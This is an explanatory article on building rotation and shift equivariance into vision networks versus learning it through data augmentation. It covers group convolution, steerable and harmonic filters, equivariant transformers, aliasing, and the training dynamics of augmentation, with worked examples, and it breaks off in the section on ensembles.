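# Learning equivariance from data or building it into the architecture: the evidence from vision models

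## What are invariance and equivariance, and what are the two ways to obtain them?

For many images, rotating, mirroring or shifting the picture either leaves its meaning unchanged or changes it in a way that follows directly from the transformation. A computer vision model should respect these symmetries, and engineers can make it do so in two ways. They can constrain the network's layers so that it obeys the symmetry whatever it learns, or they can train an unconstrained network on transformed copies of its examples until it behaves much as if it had the constraint.

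For example, a slice of tissue can land on a microscope slide at any angle, so its image has no correct orientation. A model that classifies the slice as tumour or healthy tissue should be invariant to rotation, giving the same answer when the slide is turned. A model that segments the slice, marking which pixels belong to the tumour, should be equivariant, so that its mask turns with the tissue.

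Ordinary networks are often neither invariant nor equivariant. Veeling, Linmans and colleagues (2018), in *Rotation Equivariant CNNs for Digital Pathology*, ran a standard network on a region of tissue at 32 different angles, turned each predicted tumour map back to the starting position, and compared the maps. The maps should have been nearly identical, but they fluctuated erratically. Burgess, Nirschl and colleagues (2024), in *Orientation-invariant autoencoders learn robust representations for shape profiling of cells and organelles*, found the same problem when grouping cells by shape. They trained an autoencoder, a network whose encoder compresses each image into a short list of numbers, and applied a clustering algorithm to the results. The algorithm put a synthetic cell and a rotated copy of it in different clusters 58% of the time, compared with 7.4% when the encoder was constrained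 to ignore orientation.

### The definitions, on a four-pixel image

A symmetry group is a set of transformations that one can compose and undo. The quarter-turns of an image are a small example: do nothing (written $e$), or turn clockwise by 90° ($r$), 180° ($r^2$) or 270° ($r^3$). Applying any two in succession has the same effect as one transformation on the list, and each has an inverse on the list. The group is written $G$, and its size here is $|G| = 4$. Adding mirror images gives the eight symmetries of a square. The shifts of an endless pixel grid form an infinite group.

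The group's action is the rule for what each transformation does to a given kind of object. A quarter-turn moves the pixels of a picture, adds 90° to a compass bearing, and leaves the label "tumour" unchanged. The notation $gx$ means the result of applying the transformation $g$ to $x$. The orbit of $x$ is the set of all $gx$ for $g$ in the group.

The table lists the orbit of a 2×2 image with brightness values 1 and 2 in the top row and 3 and 4 in the bottom row. It also shows three functions that a program might compute from each version of the image.

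| Transformation | Image (top row / bottom row) | Sum of pixels | Mask of pixels brighter than 2 | Top-left pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $e$ | 1 2 / 3 4 | 10 | 0 0 / 1 1 | 1 |
| $r$ | 3 1 / 4 2 | 10 | 1 0 / 1 0 | 3 |
| $r^2$ | 4 3 / 2 1 | 10 | 1 1 / 0 0 | 4 |
| $r^3$ | 2 4 / 1 3 | 10 | 0 1 / 0 1 | 2 |

The sum is invariant, meaning that $f(gx) = f(x)$ for every $g$ in the group and every image $x$. The mask is equivariant, meaning that $f(gx) = g f(x)$, so turning the image and then computing the mask gives the same result as computing the mask and then turning it. The top-left pixel is neither invariant nor equivariant. An orbit can contain fewer images than the group has elements. For example, the orbit of a uniformly grey image contains only that image, since no turn changes it.

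In $f(gx) = g f(x)$, the $g on the right can act differently from the $g$ on the left, so Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, write the two actions with different symbols. Invariance is the special case in which the action on the output does nothing. They also explain why equivariance matters even when the final answer should be invariant. A network recognises a face partly from the arrangement of eyes and mouth, and later layers could not detect that arrangement if early layers had discarded position and orientation. The usual design therefore stacks equivariant layers and discards orientation only at the end.

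Real networks mostly satisfy these equations approximately, so researchers need an equivariance error, a measure of how far a model departs from them. In general form it is the average, over images $x$ and transformations $g$, of some distance

$$d\big(f(gx),\; g f(x)\big).$$

Invariance and equivariance can be measured with different distances. Zhang's *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (2019) uses three: the distance between a network's internal features for a shifted image and the shifted features of the original; how often two shifted copies of an image receive the same class; and, for networks that generate images, how closely the output for a shifted input matches the shifted output. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares the class probabilities for the original and transformed inputs using the Kullback–Leibler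 divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It also reports accuracy, which is wise because a model that gives every image the same answer would be perfectly invariant but useless.

How invariant a network appears also depends on where in the network one measures. In *When Do Histology Foundation Models Need Geometric Test-Time Augmentation?*, Chen, Foit and colleagues (2026) showed tissue patches in all eight orientations of the square to nine large models pretrained on tissue images and six general-purpose ones. The two groups were about equally invariant internally, with an average cosine similarity between views of 0.953 for the tissue models and 0.942 for the others (1 would mean that the representations of all eight views point in the same direction). But the prediction from a single view matched the prediction averaged over all eight views 97.0%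 of the time for the tissue models and 91.2% for the general ones. Chen and colleagues attribute this gap to the tissue models placing images farther from the decision boundary, so that a change of the same size in the representation alters the prediction less often. Consistent predictions are therefore weak evidence that a network's internal representation is invariant.

### Which symmetries a network has before training

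A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image and records in a map how strongly each location matches. It uses the same weights at every location, so if the image moves three pixels to the right, the map moves by the same amount, whether the weights are trained or random.

Unlike translation, rotation does not commute with convolution by a single filter. Cohen and Welling show that convolving a rotated image with a filter gives the same result as convolving the original image with the filter rotated the opposite way, and then rotating the output. For example, a filter that detects vertical edges, applied to an image rotated by 90 degrees, detects the edges that were horizontal in the original. But if a network happens to learn copies of a filter in all four orientations, the stack of four output maps is equivariant as a whole.

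Convolutional networks are only approximately equivariant even to shifts, because they shrink their feature maps as they go, typically by keeping one value out of every two. Zhang gives a small example. Keeping the larger value of each successive pair in the signal 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 gives 0 1 0 1. If the signal is first shifted by one place, wrapping around at the end, the same operation gives 1 1 1 1, and the pattern is lost. This is aliasing, the corruption of fine detail by sampling too coarsely. A shift by two places avoids this loss, but each further shrinking step doubles the smallest shift that the network handles exactly.

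A vision transformer has much less structure built into its architecture. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut the image into square patches, turn each patch into a vector, and pass the vectors through layers of self-attention. In each layer, every patch gathers a weighted average of information from all the others. The design is now common, and eight of the nine tissue models in the study by Chen and colleagues use it.

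Self-attention has an exact symmetry of its own, under reordering of the patches. Let the rows of a matrix $X$ be the patch vectors and let $P$ be a matrix that shuffles them. Attention scores every patch against every other, and shuffling the patches turns the score matrix $M$ into $PMP^\top$. The softmax function, which converts scores into weights, works row by row, so the shuffle passes straight through it. When the weights then multiply the shuffled patches, $P^\top P$ cancels, which leaves

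$$\mathrm{Attn}(PX) = P\,\mathrm{Attn}(X).$$

*REOrdering Patches Improves Vision Models* (2025) gives this proof. The symmetry is too large to be useful for images, since a network with only this symmetry would treat a photograph and a jumble of its patches as the same thing. It is also the wrong symmetry for rotation, because a quarter-turn rearranges the pixels within each patch as well as the patches. Dosovitskiy and colleagues therefore add a position embedding to each patch, a learned vector that marks its place in the sequence. This breaks the reordering symmetry without building in another. At the start of training the embeddings carry no information about two-dimensional layout, and the network has to learn all spatial relations between patches. *Grounding inductive biases in natural images* (2021) reports measurements on untrained networks that fit this account, with equivariance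 to translation in a convolutional ResNet-18 but not in a vision transformer.

### Constraint and training

A designer can build equivariance into a network by tying weights together so that $f(gx) = g f(x)$ holds for every setting of the weights. Convolution does this for shifts. Group convolution, the best-known extension, also shares each filter across rotations or reflections. The guarantee covers only the chosen group, and the designer has to know that group in advance and work out the layers for it.

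A network can learn equivariance from its training examples. In data augmentation, the engineer takes a training image $x$ with label $y$, picks a transformation $g$, and trains on $gx$ with the label $y$, or with $gy$ if the label is a mask that should be transformed too. The architecture does not change. The transformations need not form a group, and any method of producing plausible variants works. However, there is no guarantee for images or transformations outside the training set. Jegelka and Tahmasebi (2025), in *Recent developments in geometric machine learning*, note that augmentation "does not guarantee invariance everywhere". They also list methods that wrap an ordinary network, such as canonicalisation, which first puts each input in a standard pose, and orbit averaging, which runs the network on every transformed copy and averages the outputs.

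Augmentation makes a network partly equivariant and invariant. *SEIS* (2026) scores both properties in a network's internal layers. Training a ResNet-18 on shifted, rotated and otherwise linearly distorted images raised the equivariance score in its deeper layers from about 0.45 to about 0.62, and the invariance score of its deepest layer from about 0.28 to about 0.41.

A single project can learn one symmetry from data and build another into the architecture. In *Deep learning of geometrical cell division rules*, Durrmeyer, Palauqui and Andrey (2025) trained a convolutional network to predict how a plant cell will divide, given only its three-dimensional shape. The training cells were all aligned with the image axes, and the network's predictions were strongly sensitive to rotation. Randomly rotating the cells during training greatly reduced this sensitivity. The predictions also depended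 on how much blank space surrounded the cell. Convolution is supposed to build in insensitivity to position, but convolutional networks can pick up positional information from artefacts at the image border. The researchers changed the architecture to confine the computation to the inside of the cell, which almost eliminated the sensitivity to blank space.

### From digit recognition to the present doubt

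Both routes go back to early work on handwritten digits. In *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (1998), LeCun, Bottou and colleagues built knowledge about two-dimensional shapes into convolutional networks through local connections and constrained weights. In *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (2003), Simard, Steinkraus and Platt tested both routes on the MNIST digits. A plain two-layer network made 1.6% errors. Training it on elastically distorted digits, which imitate the unsteadiness of a hand, reduced that to 0.7%, and a convolutional network trained on the same distortions reached 0.4%, the best result they knew of. In 2016 Cohen and Welling extended weight sharing to quarter-turns and reflections and set new records on rotated digits and small photographs. In 2020 Dosovitskiy and colleagues dropped most of the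 built-in structure. Their transformer fell a few percentage points short of convolutional networks of similar size when trained on the 1.3 million images of ImageNet, but matched or beat the best of them with 14 to 300 million images. They concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias", where inductive bias means the assumptions built into an architecture before it sees data. Some scientific models have also dropped built-in equivariance. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, had it, but AlphaFold 3 does not, and Santos-Escriche and colleagues name several models that have followed. Direct comparisons are less one-sided. According to *Do we need equivariant models for molecule generation?* (2025), a 2020 study found no advantage for equivariant convolutional networks in image classification, while a 2022 study of segmentation on spherical images found that they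 did much better than networks trained with augmentation, even when the augmented networks had more data and more parameters.

### Four yardsticks

Some of this disagreement comes from measuring different things. Arguments for building a symmetry into the architecture usually start with sample complexity, the number of training examples needed to reach a given accuracy. Training a constrained network on a pattern in one orientation in effect trains it on all of them, while an unconstrained network needs examples of the other orientations in its training data.

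The number of parameters in a model and the amount of computation it needs can vary independently. Researchers often measure computation in FLOPs, the arithmetic operations that a model performs. Veeling and colleagues compared networks with 64 feature maps per layer. The one with built-in rotations and reflections had 119,000 weights, and the ordinary one had 902,000. Sharing a filter among eight orientations reduces the number of weights, but the computer still has to apply the filter in all eight. Which route does better can therefore depend on whether the models are compared at equal parameters or at equal computation.

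The two routes differ most, in principle, in how they handle transformations not seen in training. If the training images cover only small rotations, a network with the full rotation group built in should also handle large ones, apart from errors that the pixel grid introduces. Only an experiment can show whether a network that learned from augmented data will handle them too.

Robustness concerns changes outside the symmetry, such as noise, blur or deliberate tampering with pixels. Neither route targets these changes directly, but robustness to them may still improve. Zhang blurred the feature maps inside convolutional networks before downsampling them, to restore shift-equivariance. The networks also became more stable under noise, blur, rotation and scaling, and their accuracy on ImageNet rose.

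## How is a symmetry built into a vision network?

If every layer of a network is equivariant, the whole network is too, because each layer passes a correctly transformed input to the next. Designers therefore build in a symmetry one layer at a time. For each layer, they choose how the group acts on the input and on the output, then allow only weights for which transforming the input transforms the output in the chosen way.

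### Group convolution

An ordinary convolution produces one map of responses per filter. The first layer of Cohen and Welling's group convolution instead makes four copies of each filter, turned by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, and slides each copy over the image. Every filter then produces four maps, one per orientation, although the network has learned only one set of weights. In symbols,

$$[f\star\psi](g)=\sum_{y} f(y)\,\psi(g^{-1}y),$$

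where $f$ is the image, $\psi$ is the filter, $y$ runs over the pixels, and $g$ is any combination of a shift and a quarter-turn. If $g$ could only be a shift, this would be ordinary convolution.

A 2×2 image is enough to check the result by hand. In this example, the image has 1 and 2 in the top row and 3 and 4 in the bottom row, and the filter subtracts the bottom row from the top. The filter covers the whole image, so it has only one position, and each orientation channel holds a single number.

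| Turn of the filter | Filter (top row / bottom row) | Response to the image 1 2 / 3 4 | Response to the turned image 3 1 / 4 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $e$ | 1 1 / −1 −1 | −4 | −2 |
| $r$ | −1 1 / −1 1 | 2 | −4 |
| $r^2$ | −1 −1 / 1 1 | 4 | 2 |
| $r^3$ | 1 −1 / 1 −1 | −2 | 4 |

Turning the image by 90° moves every response down one row, and the last response moves to the top. On a larger image, each map would also turn by 90° as it moved to the next channel.

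The network then applies a nonlinearity such as ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. This gives (0, 2, 4, 0) for the original image and (0, 0, 2, 4) for the turned one. ReLU acts on each number separately and in the same way, so the second list is still the same shuffle of the first.

From the second layer on, the input has an orientation as well as a position, so the filters need both too:

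$$[f\star\psi](g)=\sum_{h\in G} f(h)\,\psi(g^{-1}h).$$

Here $G$ contains the shifts as well as the turns. Each filter now has four planes of weights, one per orientation. To turn a filter, the program turns each plane by 90° and moves it to the next orientation. In the small example, suppose the filter adds the response at its own orientation to the response at the next. The original image gives (2, 6, 4, 0) and the turned image gives (0, 2, 6, 4), which is again the same list moved on by one place. These filters can detect a combination, such as two edges meeting at a right angle, whichever way it faces.

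The general proof needs one substitution. If a transformation $u$ acts on the input, the layer receives $f(u^{-1}h)$ instead of $f(h)$. Replacing $h$ by $uh$ in the sum gives

$$\sum_{h} f(u^{-1}h)\,\psi(g^{-1}h)=\sum_{h} f(h)\,\psi\big((u^{-1}g)^{-1}h\big),$$

which is the old output read at $u^{-1}g$, or in other words the old output transformed by $u$. Nothing in this argument depends on the values of the weights.

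A classifier needs an invariant answer, so the network ends by taking the largest value over the four orientations. In the example that is 6 for both images. It matters that this step comes last. Cohen and Welling also built a version that took the maximum over orientations after every layer, and its error on rotated handwritten digits was 3.21%, against 2.28% for the network that kept orientation until the end. (An ordinary network made 5.03% errors.)

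The program can do this with an ordinary convolution routine by rotating the filters and stacking the copies into a larger bank. The four copies of each filter must also share one bias. Adding mirror images means using eight copies instead of four.

### Steerable filters and continuous rotation

Copying filters takes more computation as the number of orientations grows, and it cannot cover every angle. Steerable networks replace the copies with features that change by a known formula when the image is rotated. *General E(2)-Equivariant Steerable CNNs* (Weiler and Cesa, 2019) gives the general theory for images.

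The designer first assigns each feature a type, which is a rule for how its values change when the image rotates. Brightness is a scalar, so each value moves to a new place but doesn't change. The direction in which brightness increases is a vector, so it moves to a new place and also turns. In general, a rotation $g$ changes a feature map from $f(x)$ to $\rho(g)\,f(g^{-1}x)$, where the matrix $\rho(g)$ mixes the channels at each point. Group convolution is the case in which $\rho(g)$ permutes the orientation channels.

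A convolution that turns features of type $\rho_{\text{in}}$ into features of type $\rho_{\text{out}}$ is equivariant if its kernel $k$, the grid of weights, satisfies

$$k(gx)=\rho_{\text{out}}(g)\,k(x)\,\rho_{\text{in}}(g^{-1})$$

for every rotation $g$ and every point $x$. If both input and output are scalars, the matrices disappear and the condition becomes $k(gx)=k(x)$. The kernel must then have the same value all the way round each circle, which makes it useless for telling a vertical edge from a horizontal one. Vector outputs allow more. The condition becomes $k(gx)=g\,k(x)$, and one solution is a kernel whose value at each point is an arrow pointing away from the centre. Applied to an image, it produces an arrow towards the brighter side.

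Because the condition is linear, its solutions are weighted sums of a fixed set of basis kernels. The software computes the basis before training, and the network learns the weights. Rotation does not change a point's distance from the centre, so the kernel can vary freely with distance, and the condition restricts only how it varies around each circle about the centre.

Worrall, Garbin and colleagues (2016), in *Harmonic Networks*, had already used the natural functions for this purpose, the circular harmonics. These are waves that complete a whole number of cycles around the circle. With $r$ and $\phi$ for the distance and angle of a point from the filter's centre, their filters have the form

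$$W_m(r,\phi)=R(r)\,e^{i(m\phi+\beta)}.$$

The integer $m$ is the rotation order, and the network learns the radial profile $R$ and the offset $\beta$. Rotating an image patch by $\theta$ has the same effect on the response as replacing $\phi$ by $\phi+\theta$ in the filter, which only multiplies the complex response by $e^{im\theta}$. The magnitude of the response, which measures how strongly the filter matches, stays the same, while the phase advances by $m\theta$. This holds for every angle and requires no extra copies of the filter.

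The orders add up from layer to layer. A filter of order 1 followed by a filter of order −1 gives a feature of order 0, which is invariant. Features of different orders advance at different rates, so their sum would follow no single rule. Worrall and colleagues therefore keep a separate stream for each order.

This convenience restricts the choice of nonlinearity. Applying ReLU to each component of a vector breaks the symmetry because it leaves (1, 0) unchanged but maps (−1, 0), the same vector after a half-turn, to zero. Harmonic networks use nonlinearities that change the magnitude of each feature but not its phase. Weiler and Cesa note that features of the shuffling type avoid this problem and tend to perform very well, but each one takes up $|G|$ channels.

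### Equivariant transformers

Attention's symmetry under reordering does not cover quarter-turns, which also change the vector, or token, that represents each patch. *Eq.Bot* (2026), a paper on robot control, gives the conditions for the input tokens to transform correctly. Let $P_g$ be the matrix that rearranges the pixels within a patch, $E$ the matrix that converts the patch to a token, and $Q_g$ the action that the designer has chosen for tokens. The patch embedding must satisfy

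$$E P_g = Q_g E,$$

so that turning a patch and then embedding it gives the same token as embedding it and then applying $Q_g$. The positional embeddings must satisfy $e_{\sigma(i)}=Q_g e_i$, where $\sigma(i)$ is the place to which the turn moves patch $i$. Nothing in a standard vision transformer enforces either condition.

In *Vanilla Group Equivariant Vision Transformer*, Fu, Xie and colleagues (2026) satisfy the first condition by embedding the patches with a group convolution. Each token then has orientation channels, which $Q_g$ shuffles. For the positional embeddings, they sort the places in the patch grid into orbits and give all the places in an orbit the same vector, so the four corners share one. The models in *Quick ViTs* (Nordström, Edstedt and colleagues, 2025) respect all eight symmetries of the square, but their corners can have different vectors as long as the group's action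 turns each one into the others. In *REViT*, Zaheer, Holston and Park (2026) regard positional encoding as the biggest obstacle to a simple equivariant transformer and remove it. They compute the inputs to attention with group convolutions, whose outputs already depend on how the image is arranged.

Attention computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector from each token. The inner product of one token's query with another's key determines how much of the second token's value goes to the first. The matrices that produce these vectors must commute with $Q_g$. Fu and colleagues achieve this by repeating blocks of weights in a cyclic pattern, much as a group convolution does in its later layers. Queries and keys then transform by $Q_g$ as well.

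The attention scores need no further change if $Q_g$ is orthogonal, meaning that $Q_g^\top Q_g$ is the identity matrix. Rotations, reflections and shuffles of coordinates all have this property. For a query $q$ and a key $k$,

$$(Q_g q)^\top (Q_g k)=q^\top Q_g^\top Q_g k=q^\top k.$$

An orthogonal transformation preserves lengths and angles, so it also preserves inner products. For instance, (1, 2) and (3, 4) have inner product 11. A quarter-turn takes them to (−2, 1) and (−4, 3), whose inner product is 8 + 3 = 11. The attention weights therefore stay the same, and since each value is transformed by $Q_g$, so is their weighted sum.

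The rest of the network must also preserve the symmetry. Transformers usually apply GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, to each number separately. This operation commutes with shuffling the numbers, but not with most other orthogonal transformations. Nordström and colleagues store features in a different basis, where the linear layers need fewer operations. They therefore convert the features to the basis in which the symmetry shuffles the numbers before each GELU, and convert them back afterwards. They also restrict the class token, an extra token that gathers information for the final prediction, to the invariant part of the feature space.

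The same approach works for other architectures. In *Rotation Equivariant Mamba for Vision Tasks*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) apply it to a network that reads image patches in sequence along four scanning paths and updates a running state. Turning the image changes the order in which the network reads the patches, so they chose four paths that are quarter-turns of one another. They also made the other modules equivariant, and they prove that the network has zero equivariance error for quarter-turns.

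### Where the pixel grid breaks the guarantee

These guarantees are exact only if the transformation maps the pixel grid onto itself. Weiler and Cesa point out that the only turns and reflections that do this on a square grid are the eight symmetries of the square. After a turn of 30°, most of the new pixels fall between the old ones, so the program has to interpolate their values from neighbouring pixels, which loses fine detail. The corners of the image also move out of the frame, leaving the frame's corners blank.

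Image borders also disrupt shift equivariance. When a camera moves, some content leaves the picture and new content enters. Convolutional layers also usually pad the edges of the image with zeros. Edixhoven, Lengyel and van Gemert found in *Using and Abusing Equivariance* (2023) that padding strongly affected how well group-convolutional networks handled unseen rotations, but they could not explain why.

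The filters of a steerable network have to fit on the grid too. The eight pixels around the centre of a 3×3 filter lie at multiples of 45°, so the wave $\cos 8\phi$ equals 1 at all of them. On this grid, the wave is identical to a constant and no longer transforms as it should. Weiler and Cesa therefore discard waves that are too fine for the circle on which they lie. The remaining error can be small, but it is rarely zero. In *Image-to-Image Translation Framework Embedded with Rotation Symmetry Priors*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) build filters from smooth functions that they can rotate to any angle. They prove that their layers are exactly equivariant on a continuous plane, but for pixels they give only an upper bound on the error.

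Downsampling can break a network's equivariance even to quarter-turns. Suppose a layer takes the maximum over windows two pixels wide, moving two pixels at a time, on an image five pixels wide. The windows cover columns 1–4 and leave out column 5. After the image is given a half-turn, the layer leaves out the original column 1 instead. Edixhoven and colleagues show that a layer with window width $k$ and step $s$, applied to a square image of width $i$, is exactly equivariant to quarter-turns only if $i-k$ is a multiple of $s$.

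A one-pixel change in image width can determine whether a network designed to be invariant to rotation actually is. Edixhoven and colleagues trained a small network with group convolution and pooling over orientations to tell an image from its own quarter-turn, which should be impossible for an invariant network. It succeeded perfectly on an image 32 pixels wide and failed on one 33 pixels wide. Networks also learn to use this flaw when they aren't trained to detect rotation. In a group-convolutional ResNet-18 trained to classify ImageNet photographs, the equivariance error of the last stage rose during training until it was higher than at random initialisation. The flaw also affected accuracy on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. After training on images without added rotations, a network with the right input size averaged 93.4% accuracy over the four quarter-turns of the test images,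 while a misaligned one averaged 79.2%. On upright images alone, the misaligned network did slightly better, with 94.8% against 93.4%.

Aliasing is a more general problem. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) shows that when an image moves, aliased detail moves by the wrong distance and sometimes in the wrong direction. For example, a wave with six cycles across eight pixels has the same samples as a wave with two cycles, so the pixels show a two-cycle wave. If the six-cycle wave moves slightly to the right, the two-cycle wave moves three times as far to the left.

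Both downsampling and nonlinearities cause aliasing. Squaring a sine wave, for example, gives a wave of twice the frequency. ReLU and GELU also create high frequencies, which the grid may be too coarse to represent. Gruver and colleagues measured how much each layer of a trained network adds to its equivariance error under very small transformations. In convolutional networks, much of the error came from downsampling and nonlinearities. In vision transformers, the largest source was the patch embedding, a convolution that moves a whole patch at a time.

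### Filtering out the aliasing

The standard way to make downsampling less sensitive to shifts is to first apply a low-pass filter, a blur that removes detail too fine for the smaller grid. In Zhang's example, shifting the signal 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 by one place changed the downsampled output from 0 1 0 1 to 1 1 1 1. If the layer instead takes the maximum of every pair of neighbours, blurs the result with weights ¼, ½ and ¼, and then keeps every second value, the outputs are 0.5 1 0.5 1 and 0.75 0.75 0.75 0.75. They still differ, but by at most 0.25 rather than 1. A sharper filter would remove more of the difference.

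Nonlinearities need an extra step because they add high frequencies to a feature map. In their 2021 work on image generators, Karras and colleagues enlarged each feature map before applying the nonlinearity, as Gruver and colleagues describe. The finer grid can represent the new frequencies, and a low-pass filter can remove them before the map returns to its original size.

Another approach is to choose the sampling grid based on the feature map itself, so that the grid moves with the image. Adaptive polyphase sampling does this and gives exact results for whole-pixel shifts if the image wraps around at its edges. In *Group Equivariant Subsampling*, Xu, Kim and colleagues (2021) built exactly equivariant downsampling layers for translations, then extended them to other groups, including rotations.

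Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, designed a transformer that also handles shifts by a fraction of a pixel. They replaced the patch embedding with several convolutions that shrink the image gradually, with a low-pass filter at each step, because blurring the image enough to shrink it by a factor of 16 in one step would destroy most of its detail. They also temporarily enlarged the feature maps at every GELU, as Karras and colleagues had done, and removed the positional encoding.

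The model also needs a different form of attention, because ordinary attention is not equivariant to these shifts. It is based on XCiT, a transformer in which attention compares channels instead of patches. For each pair of channels, the attention layer multiplies the two maps position by position and adds up the products. Shifting both maps together leaves this sum unchanged, for the same reason that an orthogonal transformation leaves an inner product unchanged. The layer then uses the sums as coefficients for mixing the channels, so its output shifts with its input.

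Michaeli and Soudry compared three versions of a small XCiT on ImageNet. They measured consistency, the share of images whose predicted class stays the same after a random shift that wraps the image around at its edges.

| Model | Accuracy | Consistency, whole-pixel shifts | Consistency, half-pixel shifts | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.0% | 91.4% | 89.8% | 69 hours |
| Adaptive sampling | 81.3% | 100.0% | 94.0% | 98 hours |
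| Alias-free | 81.8% | 99.5% | 99.4% | 487 hours |

The alias-free model falls just short of perfect consistency because GELU still creates some frequencies that the enlarged grid cannot represent. Replacing GELU with a polynomial would make the layer exact, but doing so reduced accuracy substantially. The model was also more robust than the other two to realistic shifts, in which content leaves the frame instead of wrapping around. Its sevenfold training time comes mainly from repeatedly enlarging and shrinking feature maps. Michaeli and Soudry do this with Fourier transforms, which current graphics processors seem to run inefficiently.

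## How does an ordinary network acquire a symmetry through training?

Data augmentation changes the loss, the number that training reduces. Let $\ell(f(x),y)$ be the error of a model $f$ on an image $x$ with label $y$. If training covers the whole group evenly, the loss becomes

$$L_{\text{aug}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\ell\big(f(gx),\,gy\big).$$

For a continuous group, such as all rotations, an integral replaces the sum. In practice, the training program usually estimates this average by drawing one random transformation each time it uses an image.

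### Averaging over the orbit

Most losses stay the same if the prediction and the label undergo the same transformation. A pixel-by-pixel comparison of two masks, for example, gives the same error after both masks make a quarter-turn. So one can turn each prediction back to the original position before comparing it with the original label, and then average the results. This is orbit averaging:

$$\bar f(x)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G} g^{-1}f(gx).$$

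The averaged predictor $\bar f$ is exactly equivariant for any $f$. If the loss is convex in the prediction, as squared error and cross-entropy are, then by Jensen's inequality the loss of an average is at most the average of the losses, so $L_{\text{aug}}(\bar f)\le L_{\text{aug}}(f)$.

Suppose a model gives the four quarter-turns of a tumour image the scores 0.9, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.4, where the correct score is 1. The squared errors average 0.125. The mean score is 0.7, and its squared error is 0.09. The difference, 0.035, is the variance of the four scores. Shen, Nowara and colleagues (2025) prove in *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance* that squared error always splits into the loss of the orbit-averaged prediction plus the spread of the predictions around it, which is zero only for an equivariant model.

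So some equivariant predictor always does at least as well on the augmented loss. It doesn't follow that training finds one, because training adjusts weights, and the loss of a deep network is not convex in its weights. A network with a single unit is enough to show the difference. Take images with two pixels, let the symmetry be swapping them, and let the network be

$$f(x)=(w_1x_1+w_2x_2)^2.$$

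The training images are (1, 1) and (1, −1), both with label 4, and augmentation adds (−1, 1) with the same label. The weights (2, 0) and (0, 2) each fit all three images perfectly, but neither network is invariant. The first computes $4x_1^2$, which gives 4 for the image (1, 0) and 0 for its mirror image (0, 1). Averaging the two predictors gives $2x_1^2+2x_2^2$, which is invariant for every input and still fits the data. Averaging their weights instead gives (1, 1), and that network outputs 0 for the image (1, −1), where it should output 4. No choice of $w_1$ and $w_2$ produces $2x_1^2+2x_2^2$, so this architecture cannot represent the predictor that the convexity argument supports.

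### Gradient descent near equivariant weights

What gradient descent does with the augmented loss is therefore a separate matter. Nordenfors, Ohlsson and Flinth (2023), in *Optimization Dynamics of Equivariant and Augmented Neural Networks*, start by moving the transformation from the image to the weights. In the two-pixel network, swapping the pixels has the same effect as swapping $w_1$ and $w_2$. In general, if $R(A)$ is the ordinary loss of a network with weights $A$, the augmented loss is

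$$R_{\text{aug}}(A)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}R(gA),$$

where $gA$ is the correspondingly transformed set of weights. Equivariant layers are those with $gA=A$ for every $g$, which in the example means $w_1=w_2$. Since $R_{\text{aug}}$ has the same value at $A$ and at $gA$, its gradient at an equivariant point must be symmetric too. A gradient step then changes $w_1$ and $w_2$ by the same amount, and the network stays equivariant. In fact it takes the same step that a constrained network would take without augmentation.

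This result has several conditions:

- Augmentation must cover the group evenly, and the group must be compact. Every finite group qualifies, and so do all rotations about a point, but unlimited shifts do not.
- The nonlinearities must be equivariant, and the loss must not change when prediction and label transform together.
- The architecture must be compatible with the symmetry. It is enough that transforming any layer the architecture allows gives another layer that it allows. Ordinary 3×3 filters satisfy this for quarter-turns, but lopsided filters, with weights in only some of the corners, do not.
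- The trainable numbers must act as perpendicular, equally scaled coordinates on the space of layers. Otherwise a gradient step can point out of the equivariant set.

Even then, the theorem guarantees only that a network that starts out equivariant remains so. Ordinary networks start from random weights, and whether they approach the equivariant set depends on its stability, which augmentation doesn't guarantee. In the two-pixel example, (1, 1) is a minimum for a network with the constraint $w_1=w_2$. Without the constraint, gradient descent from (1.01, 0.99) widens the gap between the weights until they reach (2, 0). Nordenfors and colleagues prove that the constrained and augmented networks have the same stationary points within the equivariant set, but that some of those points can be stable for the constrained network and unstable for the augmented one, though not the reverse.

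One can read this as evidence for either route. The constraint pulls a network more strongly towards symmetric solutions, but it can trap the network in a bad one. In the example, leaving the equivariant set reduces the summed squared error on the two original images from 16 to 0, but the resulting network is invariant only on its training data.

Nordenfors and colleagues also measured how far the weights drift from the equivariant set in practice. They trained small convolutional networks on the MNIST digits with quarter-turn invariance imposed, then removed the constraint and continued training with augmentation. With cross-shaped filters, which satisfy the compatibility condition, and gradients computed on the whole training set, the weights were still within about $10^{-7}$ of the equivariant set after 50 passes through the data. They drifted more under stochastic gradient descent, which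 computes each step from a small batch of images. Fifty steps with batches of 100 images moved the weights about $5\times10^{-3}$ away, and with batches of one image they drifted much farther.

A penalty can provide the missing stability. Nordenfors and Flinth (2025), in *Data Augmentation and Regularization for Learning Group Equivariance*, add a term proportional to the squared size of the non-equivariant part of the weights. They prove that, under mild smoothness assumptions, a large enough penalty makes the weights converge to the equivariant set exponentially fast. On MNIST, with a penalty strength of 1, networks trained with augmentation stayed close to the set, while networks trained without augmentation drifted considerably. At a strength of 0.0001, the augmented networks drifted too. A strong penalty has the same drawback as the constraint, since in the two-pixel example it would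 push the network back to (1, 1), where the error is 16.

### Ensembles are equivariant on average

In the two-pixel example, if the starting weights are drawn from a distribution that is symmetric in the two pixels, gradient descent ends at $4x_1^2$ as often as at $4x_2^2$. The average over many training runs is $2x_1^2+2x_2^2$, the invariant predictor that no single network could represent.

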